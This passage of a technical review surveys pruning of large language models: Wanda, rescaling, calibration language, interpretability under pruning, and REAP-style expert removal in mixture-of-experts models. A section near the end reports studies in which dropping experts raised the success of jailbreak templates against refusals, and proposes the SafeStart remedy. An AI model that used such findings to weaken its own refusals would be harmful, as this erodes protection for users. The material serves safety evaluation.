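| Wanda's score | 7.95 | 7.26 | 8.86 |

Comparing weights within each row worked better than comparing them across the whole layer for all three scores. It also worked better for every OPT and BLOOM model tested, but slightly worse for two image classifiers. The researchers concluded that pruning a language model well requires balancing the removals across outputs. This may be because later layers can depend heavily on an output with small values, and a single layer's reconstruction error doesn't reflect that dependence.

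The table's last column is the same for all three scores because weights in the same matrix column share an input, so only their size affects the ranking. Comparing weights within matrix columns nearly halves the perplexity of magnitude pruning, from 17.29 to 8.86, without calibration text, and guarantees that each outlier input keeps half its weights.

Wanda's simpler score also did slightly better than SparseGPT's within rows, 7.26 against 7.41. SparseGPT's score predicts the error after the other weights have been corrected, but this experiment left out the correction.

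### Results in 2023

Sun and colleagues tested Wanda mainly on LLaMA and LLaMA-2. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text for their smallest and largest LLaMA models:

| Method | LLaMA-7B, 50% | LLaMA-7B, 2:4 | LLaMA-65B, 50% | LLaMA-65B, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 5.68 | 5.68 | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 42.13 | 5.90 | 7.11 |
| SparseGPT | 7.22 | 11.00 | 4.57 | 6.28 |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 11.53 | 4.57 | 6.25 |

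At 50% sparsity, Wanda and SparseGPT are practically tied. With the 2:4 pattern, SparseGPT does better on the smallest models and Wanda is level or slightly ahead on the largest. Average accuracy on seven standard tests shows the same trend. LLaMA-7B scored 59.99% before pruning. At 50% sparsity, it scored 54.21% with Wanda and 54.94% with SparseGPT. With the 2:4 pattern, it scored 48.53% with Wanda and 50.60% with SparseGPT.

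An alternative to pruning a large model is to use a smaller dense one. With half its weights removed without a fixed pattern, LLaMA-65B scored 66.67%, compared with 65.38% for the dense LLaMA-30B. With the 2:4 pattern it scored 62.84%, so the dense LLaMA-30B was the better choice. This weakens the case for pruning on GPUs, because they can speed up the 2:4 pattern but gain little from scattered zeros.

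The speed-up was modest. On an NVIDIA A6000 chip, the 2:4 pattern made the matrix multiplications in LLaMA-65B between 1.54 and 1.63 times as fast. The gain for a full run of LLaMA-7B was smaller, at 1.24 times as fast (251 milliseconds instead of 312), because a model also does work that the pattern doesn't speed up. These measurements date from 2023. In the more recent measurements described earlier, Lee and colleagues found a gain only when the chip had many tokens to process at once.

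Wanda's clearest advantage was pruning speed. Computing the scores took 0.54 seconds for LLaMA-7B, against 203 for SparseGPT, and 5.6 seconds for LLaMA-65B, against 1,353. These times exclude running the calibration text through the model, which both methods require. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later timed a single layer and found a much smaller gap, 4.92 seconds for Wanda against 31.07 for SparseGPT.

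Wanda also needs less calibration text than SparseGPT. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, Wanda estimates 4,096 norms, while SparseGPT estimates a Hessian with more than 8 million distinct entries. When Sun and colleagues used one passage instead of 128, Wanda's perplexity on LLaMA-7B rose from 7.26 to 7.66 (their appendix gives 7.46), while SparseGPT's rose to 10.22. A single passage of 2,048 tokens is too little to determine the Hessian of such a layer, and SparseGPT can invert the matrix only because it adds a small amount to the diagonal.

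### When the missing correction matters

Sun and colleagues also combined Wanda's mask with a SparseGPT-style correction of the surviving weights. The correction did not improve LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, and with the 2:4 pattern it lowered perplexity slightly, from 11.53 to 10.89. They took these results as evidence that a large language model already contains a good sparse network made up of its original weights.

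Wanda may preserve trained-in behaviour better than SparseGPT because it doesn't change the weights it keeps. SparseGPT refits those weights to web text, which might disturb a behaviour such as refusal. Wanda can still remove a weight that a refusal needs.

At higher sparsity, Wanda fails. With 70% of the weights removed, LLaMA-7B's perplexity was 84.50. The correction lowered it to 29.65, which was still five times the dense model's. At 80%, perplexity was about 5,000 with Wanda and about 200 with SparseGPT. Sun and colleagues suggested using a small dense model instead of pruning that far.

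Retraining closes part of the gap. Training small add-on matrices for half a day on one GPU raised the 2:4 version of LLaMA-7B from 48.53% to 54.46%. Training all the surviving weights for three days on four GPUs raised it to 56.19%, compared with 59.99% for the dense model.

### Newer models lose more

Models released since 2023 are harder to prune with Wanda, as they are with SparseGPT. In tests by Yu and colleagues, removing half the weights raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B by 25%, from 5.12 to 6.41, and that of LLaMA-3 8B by 61%, from 6.14 to 9.86. The 2:4 pattern raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3 8B to 25.19 and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.85 to 61.50. The perplexity of the larger Qwen2.5-72B rose much less, from 3.88 to 6.69.

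Whether Wanda or SparseGPT works better on newer models depends on the test. Lee and colleagues' Qwen3-32B solved far more competition mathematics problems when pruned with SparseGPT than with Wanda. *Beyond Size* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2023) found the reverse on two programming tests with the smaller Qwen3-8B, which averaged 64.20% unpruned, 34.81% when pruned with Wanda, and 25.00% when pruned with SparseGPT.

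### Adding gradients to the score

Wanda considers each layer separately, so its score contains nothing about how later layers use an output. Gradients do contain this information, because the gradient of a weight measures how much the whole model's prediction error changes when that weight changes slightly. Das and colleagues therefore extended the score to

|W_ij| × ‖X_j‖₂ + 100 × |W_ij| × ‖G_ij‖₁

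where ‖G_ij‖₁ adds up the sizes of the weight's gradients on the calibration passages, ignoring their signs. Gradients are tiny compared with activations, hence the factor of 100, which worked best in their trials.

The theoretical case for this formula is loose. Das and colleagues rederived Optimal Brain Surgeon without assuming that the gradients are zero after training, and got a score that subtracts the gradient term. Pruning LLaMA-2-7B with that score gave a perplexity above 9,000, so they added the term instead. They also had to ignore the signs of the gradients. With a score based on gradients alone, perplexity was 7.17 when they added up the sizes and 119.72 when they added up the signed values, which can cancel out.

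The new score improved on Wanda nearly everywhere, but by little. LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity at 50% sparsity fell from 6.92 to 6.86. The paper's revised version adds more recent models, again at 50% sparsity:

| Model and tests | Dense | SparseGPT | Wanda | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge and reasoning | 35.44 | 24.63 | 23.73 | 24.76 |
| Qwen3-14B, knowledge and reasoning | 49.23 | 45.82 | 46.31 | 47.58 |
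| Qwen3-8B, programming | 64.20 | 25.00 | 34.81 | 36.02 |
| Qwen3-14B, programming | 63.54 | 37.50 | 50.26 | 50.67 |

The gain over Wanda holds on these models, but it is at most 1.3 points in the table, while pruning lowers Qwen3-8B's programming score by nearly 30 points. Computing the gradients also takes 62 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-weight model, whereas Wanda can work on one layer at a time.

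Other scores depend more heavily on tuning. *Z-Pruner* (Bhuiyan, Adib and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each weight lies from the average of the rescaled matrix, cubes that distance, and multiplies it by a function of the input. It uses one function for OPT models and another for LLaMA models, so someone pruning a new model family would have to find out which fits.

### Rescaling the surviving weights

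Removing weights makes a layer's outputs smaller on average, and the loss accumulates from layer to layer. Yu and colleagues reverse some of this with a simple rescaling, part of what they call statistical correction. For each column of the pruned matrix, they compute the energy, the sum of the squared distances of its weights from the column's original mean. They then stretch the weights around that mean by

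√(energy before pruning / energy after pruning)

and set the removed weights back to zero. They repeat the procedure for each row. If the mean is zero and the squared weights in a row add up to 1 before pruning and 0.64 after, the rescaling multiplies every surviving weight by 1.25. Unlike SparseGPT's correction, this uses no activations, so it doesn't fit the weights to the calibration text.

They also suspected that outlier inputs inflate the importance of every weight in their columns, so they replaced the input norm in the score with the fourth root of the input's variance. An input that varies 100 times as much then counts 10 times as much instead of 100. The new score is also lower for weights in columns where the weights vary widely.

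Most of the improvement comes from the rescaling. With half the weights of Qwen2.5-7B removed, perplexity was 10.60 with plain Wanda, 7.75 with Wanda and rescaling, and 7.67 with the new score and rescaling. The method added less than half a second to the time Wanda took on one layer. On LLaMA-2-13B at 70% sparsity, perplexity was 45.77 with Wanda, 18.04 with SparseGPT, and 10.52 with the full method.

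These are the average accuracies on standard tests with the 2:4 pattern:

| Model | Dense | Wanda | Wanda, rescaled | New score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.18 | 43.11 | 60.64 | 62.55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.81 | 50.46 | 63.08 | 63.70 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75.12 | 68.62 | 67.89 | 67.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.69 | 71.75 | 71.77 | 71.74 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 72.72 | 51.03 | 52.78 | 51.47 |
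| LLaMA-3 70B | 80.05 | 61.40 | 49.23 | 59.53 |

The two smaller Qwen models, which lost the most with plain Wanda, improve a great deal. The larger Qwen models don't improve, and rescaling alone raises LLaMA-3 70B's perplexity from 9.39 to 54.02. The new score undoes most of that damage but still leaves the model slightly worse than plain Wanda does. Anyone using the correction on a new model would have to test it first.

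The paper's accuracy figures for LLaMA-2 look too high. At 50% sparsity, the rescaled 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.35%, higher than the dense model's 59.71%. The dense and Wanda figures are identical to those Sun and colleagues published, so the comparison may mix results from two set-ups.

### Pruning some layers more than others

Sun and colleagues removed the same share of weights from every layer. A method called OWL instead sets each layer's sparsity according to how many outlier activations it has. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) tried a simpler schedule on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. They removed 20% of the weights at the first layer, increased the share steadily to 60% by the middle of the model, and kept it there to the end, for an average of 50%. Using this schedule instead of equal sparsity lowered perplexity from 212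 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT.

The best schedule may depend on the model. Protecting the early layers makes sense if their errors carry into every later layer, but Frantar and Alistarh found the later layers of OPT and BLOOM the most sensitive. Gupte and colleagues call their result preliminary. They tested their schedule on only one model, did not compare it with OWL, and gave no perplexity for the dense model, so it is unclear how much of the damage the schedule prevents.

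### The language of the calibration text

Most pruning experiments calibrate on English text. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, tested whether a model pruned for use in another language should be calibrated on that language. They took chat versions of Llama 3 and Aya 23, a family trained for many languages, and removed half the weights with Wanda or SparseGPT. They did this for each of seven calibration languages, using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens each time.

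Perplexity was lowest when the calibration and test languages matched. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Test language | Dense | Wanda, English text | Wanda, matching text | SparseGPT, English text | SparseGPT, matching text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 10.7 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| Arabic | 13.7 | 44.5 | 30.1 | 39.8 | 19.1 |
| Swahili | 11.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 | 33.6 | 16.1 |
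| Chinese | 14.2 | 35.6 | 31.6 | 32.4 | 22.3 |

SparseGPT benefits more from matching text, presumably because it uses the text to choose which weights to remove and also to adjust the ones that remain.

The advantage is much less reliable on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Calibrating on text in the test's language gave the best score in 54% of comparisons for Llama 3 8B pruned with Wanda and 29% for Aya 23 8B. With seven languages, chance would give 14%, so matching the language helps, but the differences were often within the margin of error. On a Spanish reading test, Llama 3 pruned with Wanda scored higher after calibration on German (57.3%) than on Spanish (55.1%).

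No calibration language prevented a large loss of factual knowledge. When Llama 3 8B answered questions from memory, its score in German fell from 27.0 to between 5.4 and 6.6 after Wanda pruning, depending on the calibration language. In English it fell from 38.6 to about 20 at best. Mixing languages did not make the results more predictable. A mixture of all seven languages worked well with SparseGPT on the reading test, but a mixture of English and Russian did badly in almost every case.

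Kurz and colleagues suggest that calibrating on matching text preserves language-specific features, such as common word sequences, but not the knowledge and reasoning that the model uses in every language. Perplexity mostly reflects those language-specific features, which would explain why it improves when test scores don't. Their results give reason to doubt that calibrating on text from one domain will protect everything the model does in that domain.

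### Whether interpretability tools still work

Researchers try to interpret a model's internal activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature represents something recognisable, such as words beginning with S. Researchers can then switch a feature off and see how the model's behaviour changes. But they train the autoencoder on the dense model's activations, and pruning changes those activations.

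Gupte and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much worse the autoencoder's reconstruction can get. The limit grows with the average squared change in the activations, which the layer-wise objective also measures. Magnitude pruning minimises this quantity only if all inputs are equally large and uncorrelated. Wanda accounts for differences in input size, and SparseGPT also accounts for correlations between inputs, so SparseGPT should do the least harm.

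They then tested existing autoencoders on four models at 50% sparsity, without retraining them. These are the results for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, where the autoencoders suffered most:

| Model | Predictions preserved | Unwanted association removed | Effect limited to one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |
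| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |

The first column measures how well the model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. For the second, the researchers switch off selected features to remove an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. The third measures whether switching off the features for one concept leaves the others intact.

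Magnitude pruning barely changed the first score but cut the second by more than half and the third by almost four fifths. Someone who checked only the reconstruction would have thought the autoencoder still worked, even though switching off its features no longer had the intended effect. Wanda did much less harm but still reduced the second score by a fifth and the third by more than a quarter.

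The paper's text ranks SparseGPT above Wanda, as the theory predicts, but in its results Wanda does better on most measures for both Gemma models. SparseGPT does better on most measures for the other two models, Pythia-70M and Mistral-7B, though on only five of nine for Mistral-7B. The theory covers the change caused by one pruned layer, while the real activations have passed through many pruned layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the middle layers themselves caused the smallest changes, so the damage there probably came from earlier layers.

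Other studies also found that autoencoders work fairly well on models pruned with Wanda. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), an earlier paper by Gupte and two colleagues, found that an autoencoder trained on the dense model worked about as well on the pruned model as one trained on the pruned model itself. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) trained separate autoencoders on dense and pruned models and counted the features that had a close match in both. In Gemma 2 2B at 30% sparsity, 79% of the features had a close match after Wanda pruning, compared with 21% after magnitude pruning.

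When Borobia and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, the dense model's autoencoder still captured 97.6% of the variation in the pruned model's activations, even though pruning had badly damaged the model, raising its perplexity from 64 to about 34,000. Wanda beats magnitude pruning by a large margin on most models, but it did worse on this one at 20% to 40% sparsity. At 20%, its perplexity was 286, compared with 94 for magnitude pruning.

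The same study found that rare features survived better than common ones. In Llama 3.2 1B with half its weights removed by Wanda, 91% of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 23% of the most common fifth. This might suggest that refusals survive pruning well, since features that respond to harmful requests should be rare in ordinary text, but there are two reasons for caution. First, two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features, so some of the matches between dense and pruned models may come from the autoencoders' shared starting point. Second, when Borobia and colleagues switched off individual features, those that had survived pruning affected the model's output no more than those that hadn't.

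## REAP: removing whole experts from mixture-of-experts models

SparseGPT and Wanda set individual weights to zero throughout a model's matrices. In many recent large models, which have a mixture-of-experts design, a pruning method can instead remove whole experts, the parallel sub-networks that make up each MLP layer. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) introduced a leading method of this kind, Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning (REAP).

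### Experts, routers and memory

For each token, a small network called the router scores all the experts in a layer. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

h(x) = Σ g_j(x) · f_j(x), summed over the k selected experts

Here x is the layer's input for one token, f_j(x) is the output of expert j, and g_j(x) is that expert's gate value, a weight that the router computes from the scores. In many models, the gate values of the selected experts add up to 1. Some models also have shared experts that process every token, which the methods in this section do not prune.

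Qwen3-30B has 128 experts per layer and runs 8 for each token, so a token uses about 3 billion of the model's 30 billion weights. Kimi-K2, one of the largest open models, has 384 experts per layer and uses 32 billion of its roughly 1 trillion weights. Running only a few experts per token saves computation but not memory, because the next token may use different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) gives the size of Qwen3-30B as 61.1 gigabytes, although the model runs about as fast as a small one.

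Most of the weights are in the experts, so deleting half of the experts nearly halves the memory the model needs. It doesn't reduce the computation per token, since the router still picks eight experts from the remaining 64. The smaller model has the same design, so existing software can run it without special support for zeroed weights.

### REAP's score

REAP gives expert j the score

S_j = average of g_j(x) × ‖f_j(x)‖₂ over the calibration tokens that the router sends to expert j

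This score resembles Wanda's but rates whole experts instead of single weights. It uses the gate value in place of the weight and the size of the expert's output in place of the size of the input. After one pass over the calibration text, REAP deletes the lowest-scoring quarter or half of the experts in each layer and leaves the others unchanged.

Earlier methods counted how many tokens each expert received, or added up its contributions instead of averaging them. The choice matters for an expert that few tokens use:

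| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens received | 1,000 | 50 |
| Gate value | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Norm of output | 2 | 3 |
| Summed contributions | 200 | 60 |
| REAP's score | 0.2 | 1.2 |

REAP scores each expert by its average contribution over the tokens routed to it, so it removes A and keeps B, which contributes six times as much as A when the router selects it. Counting tokens or summing contributions would remove B instead. Lasby and colleagues chose the average to protect specialists like B.

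REAP's average also differs from the layer-wise objective, which sums squared errors over all calibration tokens. If deleting an expert only removed its own contribution, deleting A would give an error of 1,000 × 0.2² = 40 and deleting B would give 50 × 1.2² = 72, so both criteria would remove A. If B received only 20 tokens, deleting it would give an error of 28.8, so removing B would minimise the objective, but REAP would still remove A because B's score would remain 1.2.

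Protecting specialist experts might help preserve a rarely used behaviour such as refusal, but REAP's score, like the layer-wise objective, is measured only on the calibration text.

When an expert is deleted, the router uses the next-best expert in its place. The main part of the resulting error is at most g_j(x) × (‖f_j(x)‖ + ‖f_i(x)‖), where j is the deleted expert and i is its replacement. Since the replacement differs from token to token, REAP uses only the deleted expert's term, g_j(x) × ‖f_j(x)‖.

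### Pruning or merging

Merging methods average the weights of several experts into one instead of deleting any, so every expert still contributes to the model. Earlier studies found that merging beat pruning on perplexity and multiple-choice tests, but Lasby and colleagues argue that merging causes an error that pruning avoids.

Take two experts, i and j, and let r = g_i / (g_i + g_j) be the first expert's share of their combined gate value. Together they contribute

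(g_i + g_j) × (r · f_i + (1 − r) · f_j)

The router changes r from token to token. A merged expert receives the combined gate value, but its blend of the two experts is fixed at some share α. The best choice for α is the average of r, and the error that remains is the average over tokens of

(g_i + g_j)² × (r − α)² × ‖f_i − f_j‖²

Merging two experts causes no error only if the router always mixes them in the same proportion or they produce the same output. Pruning causes no error in the layer on tokens that would not have used the deleted expert, and the router can still weight each remaining expert separately. Merging should therefore do worst in models with many small experts, because their routers vary the mixture a lot.

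The derivation simplifies merging by treating the merged expert's output as a weighted average of the two original outputs. This would be correct if experts were linear, but they are not, and merging methods average the experts' weights rather than their outputs. The derivation also covers only methods that add the gate values together.

It also doesn't prove that pruning causes the smaller error. Suppose the router always selects both experts and splits a combined gate value of 0.5 between them, giving them 0.45 and 0.05 on half the tokens and the reverse on the other half. If both outputs have norm 1 and are perpendicular, merging leaves an average squared error of 0.08. Dropping one expert leaves about 0.10, not counting the error its replacement adds. Lasby and colleagues accept that neither method is better in every case, so we need experiments to compare them.

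### Results from 20 billion to 1 trillion weights

Lasby and colleagues compared REAP with two merging methods, M-SMoE and HC-SMoE, and two simpler pruning rules. One rule counts tokens, and the other, EAN, uses the size of the experts' outputs. These are the scores for Qwen3-30B with half its experts gone, in per cent:

| Method | Coding | Mathematics | Creative writing | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
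| Unpruned | 55.8 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 72.1 |
| M-SMoE (merging) | 39.7 | 83.1 | 72.5 | 45.1 |
| HC-SMoE (merging) | 36.4 | 72.8 | 0.8 | 54.2 |
| Token count (pruning) | 45.2 | 86.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
| EAN (pruning) | 53.0 | 86.4 | 70.2 | 49.3 |
| REAP (pruning) | 54.1 | 85.7 | 71.8 | 50.3 |

HC-SMoE did best on multiple choice but almost completely lost the ability to write stories. REAP had the best coding score, but was slightly behind both simpler rules in mathematics and behind M-SMoE in creative writing. REAP's advantage was clearer on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 107 billion weights, where it scored best on all three kinds of generated answers. M-SMoE did better at coding in models with a few large experts, as expected from the theory.

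The two largest models lost little coding ability when REAP removed half their experts:

| Model | Coding | Software repair | Tool use | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, unpruned | 63.6 | 54.0 | 69.0 | 75.0 |
| Token count, 50% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 19.7 | 50.6 |
| REAP, 50% | 61.9 | 52.2 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2, unpruned | 63.1 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 78.0 |
| Token count, 50% | 5.6 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 43.9 |
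| REAP, 50% | 62.4 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 64.3 |

Lasby and colleagues call this nearly lossless, meaning a drop of at most 2 percentage points, and they make that claim only for coding. Kimi-K2 lost 10 points on tool use and almost 14 on multiple choice. On tool-use tasks that take several turns, its score fell from 35.5 to 16.4. EAN did slightly better than REAP on Kimi-K2's overall tool use, scoring 57.3.

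The coding results also depended on calibrating with coding examples, since an expert that contributes little on web text may be essential for code. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on web text from C4 instead, coding accuracy collapsed, and several compressed models scored 0% because they no longer wrote coherent answers.

### Choosing experts as a group

REAP scores each expert separately, so two experts that do the same work can both get high scores and both be kept. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OptEP, which chooses the whole set together. OptEP multiplies each expert's router score by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. It tunes all these numbers at once to bring the layer's output as close as possible to the original, counting errors more heavily on tokens that use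 rarely selected experts. It then keeps the experts with the largest numbers. An optional second stage adjusts the remaining experts' weights, much as SparseGPT corrects the weights it keeps.

They calibrated every method on correct solutions that the unpruned model had written. All three models below have 128 experts per layer:

| Model and test | Experts kept | Unpruned | REAP | OptEP | OptEP, weights adjusted |
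|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, coding | 96 | 60.57 | 59.83 | 61.44 | 61.19 |
| Qwen3-30B, coding | 48 | 60.57 | 38.43 | 48.88 | 53.48 |
| Qwen3-235B, coding | 64 | 66.67 | 61.69 | 62.44 | 62.94 |
| Qwen3-235B, coding | 48 | 66.67 | 41.17 | 51.99 | 56.22 |
| Qwen3-235B, mathematics | 32 | 97.60 | 84.07 | 91.87 | 94.67 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, mathematics | 32 | 97.87 | 75.87 | 80.47 | 86.93 |

REAP usually comes close to the method that needs more computation when half or more of the experts remain, but falls well behind when fewer do. Averaging the experts' contributions, as REAP does, isn't always better than summing them. With half the experts of Qwen3-30B removed, EASY-EP, which sums the gate-weighted contributions, scored 54.73 on coding and REAP scored 52.49. None of the methods worked well on Mixtral-8x7B, which has only eight experts per layer. Removing half of them lowered its score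 on school mathematics problems from 47.61 to 11.45 with REAP, and to 28.16 with OptEP and adjusted weights.

Two other recent tests are consistent with these results. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) used REAP to remove a quarter of the experts from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The pruned model succeeded on 87 of 246 attempts and the unpruned model on 78, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026), cutting a 122-billion-weight reasoning model from 256 experts per layer to 64 made it repeat itself endlessly. The model was also quantised to 2 bits, but the experiments showed that the pruning caused the repetition.

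### Multilingual production tasks

Rasymas and Kvedaras, of the web-hosting company Hostinger, compared REAP with REAM, a newer merging method, on five of the company's own tasks. REAM uses REAP's score to choose which experts to keep, then merges the others into them without adding the gate values. In its developers' tests, REAM did slightly better than REAP at 25% with the best of ten calibration mixtures, but the two were level on average over all ten.

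The production tasks separated them. REAP was significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons and REAM in 2. The table shows the share of the unpruned model's score that remained, averaged over three short tasks, such as sorting products into categories, and two writing tasks:

| Model | Experts removed | REAP, short tasks | REAM, short tasks | REAP, writing | REAM, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
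| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 101.5% | 97.7% | 93.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 70.3% | 51.8% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 25% | 96.0% | 89.1% | 95.9% | 51.6% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 50% | 79.9% | 79.0% | 42.8% | 28.5% |

Nemotron's writing figures are less reliable, because the unpruned model scored only 12.8 out of 100 on one of the two tasks, which was to write marketing emails as web pages. REAM's two wins were both at 50%, on the task of copying a customer's brand name out of a description. The results support pruning over merging, but they don't test the theory behind REAP, which applies to merging with added gate values.

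Removing half of Qwen3-30B's experts with REAP mostly damaged the format of its emails. The share that passed all the format checks fell from 88.7% to 59.2%, but the emails that passed scored almost as well as before, 76.5 compared with 79.2. The number of emails that repeated text until they reached the length limit rose from 6 to 102 out of 2,000.

The other writing task is to write a short advertisement in a given language, opening with a translation of "This domain is". Qwen3-30B left the opening in English in 3.3% of the non-English cases before pruning and in 11.5% after losing a quarter of its experts. The calibration text may have contributed, since at least 68% of it was English and only 8.7% was answers, the rest being prompts. But English advertisements can't fail in this way, so the task exaggerates the gap between languages.

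### Refusal with fewer experts

Two of REAP's developers also worked on *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression* (Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues, 2026), a study that compressed Qwen3-30B and ERNIE-4.5-21B while varying the proportion of safety data. The results of pruning and merging experts depended heavily on this proportion, and merging with HC-SMoE was the least stable. Quantisation was generally steadier, though it also changed behaviour. Some heavily pruned models looked less erratic on fairness tests even though their answers to the same prompts had drifted further from the original model's, so a good benchmark score did not guarantee that a model still behaved like the original.

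More detailed measurements come from a related way of saving effort, which keeps every expert in memory but runs fewer of them for each token. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, tested nine models with 472 harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreak templates, which are texts meant to discourage refusal. They ran about two thirds of the usual experts, a setting that earlier work had recommended on the basis of accuracy. The attack success rate here is the share of requests that drew an answer which another model judged harmful. These are the results for seven of the models with a template that forbids apologies and disclaimers:

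| Model | Experts per token | Gate values rescaled to a fixed total | Attack success rate before | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | No | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | No | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | No | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | Yes | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 → 3 | Yes | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8 → 6 | Yes | 10.0% | −4.2 |
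| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | Yes | 86.9% | −5.3 |

The first three increases are statistically significant. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 1.8 points, too little to reveal them. General damage doesn't explain the increases, because a 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy but its attack success rate fell by 8.5 points.

The size of the effect depends on how testers measure it. Human annotators who counted only clearly harmful answers found an increase of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. Without a template, Qwen1.5-MoE's attack success rate did not change overall.

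The gate values are part of the cause. If a model doesn't rescale them after dropping experts, the selected experts contribute less in total. Potraghloo and colleagues reproduced this reduction while keeping all the experts, and the attack success rate rose in all three affected models. When they dropped the experts but restored the total contribution, the rate rose only in Qwen1.5-MoE. REAP keeps the number of experts per token the same, so its effect on refusal could be quite different.

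Most of the change happens at the start of the answer. Of the 101 responses from Qwen1.5-MoE that became harmful, 92 differed from the original response at the first token. Potraghloo and colleagues therefore propose SafeStart, which runs all the experts on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. This reduced the three increases to between −0.6 and +1.3 points and kept at least 85% of the speed gain when the chip processed 8 or 32 requests together. SafeStart worked less well with templates that dictate the opening words. In one such test on Ling-lite, the attack success rate rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 without it.

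SafeStart is designed only to restore the original model's behaviour, which may itself be unsafe. For example, Moonlight gave harmful answers to 86.9% of the disguised requests with all its experts running. *RAZOR* (2026), which introduces another expert-pruning method, also cautions against using agreement with the original model as evidence of safety.

The remedy also requires the experts that REAP deletes. The pruned model processes the prompt and generates its first words without them, so developers have to catch any loss of refusal before they deploy it.

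## Which abilities fail first

Perplexity and average accuracy each combine many abilities in one number, so they can't show which ability pruning damages first. Researchers began testing abilities separately in 2023, soon after SparseGPT and Wanda appeared.

### Remembering facts and using supplied text

In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) pruned Vicuna, a family of chatbots based on LLaMA, with magnitude pruning, SparseGPT and Wanda. They raised the sparsity in steps and noted where each score fell more than 5% below the dense model's. Perplexity barely changed until 45% to 60% sparsity, but some abilities failed at half that sparsity.

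*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) used the same 5% tolerance on a series of tasks that depend less and less on memory. In the closed-book task, the model gets only a question, such as who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*. In the open-book task, it also gets a passage containing the answer. In the overriding task, the passage gives a made-up answer, and the model has to repeat that answer instead of the one it learned in training. In the last task, the model sees 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a label, and has to work out the rule and label a new case.

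The table gives the highest sparsity at which scores stayed within the tolerance. Jin and colleagues' figures are for SparseGPT, averaged over four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights.

| Task | Jin and colleagues | Jaiswal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 30–40% | 20–25% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | – | 20–40% |
| Open-ended conversation | – | about 25% |
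| Answering from a supplied passage | 50–60% | 40–50% |
| Following a passage that contradicts training | 70% | – |
| Learning a rule from examples | 60–70% | – |

Both studies found that pruned models lose facts well before they lose the ability to use text in the prompt. This result held when Jin and colleagues made the rule-learning tasks harder by adding more numbers to each example, so the tasks were not simply too easy to reveal damage. Pruning raised OPT-30B's score on the overriding task by 9.7%, perhaps because a weaker memory interferes less with using the passage.

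Jaiswal and colleagues also found that summaries of news articles stayed good at 50% sparsity, although quality dropped more for long articles than for short ones. In conversation, the pruned models repeated themselves more. Models pruned in the 2:4 pattern failed the 5% tolerance on every kind of task.

### Mathematics and code in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, often thousands of tokens, so they depend heavily on generating long text, which pruning tends to damage. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of two such models. DeepSeek had made both by training existing Llama and Qwen models on the output of its large reasoning model R1.

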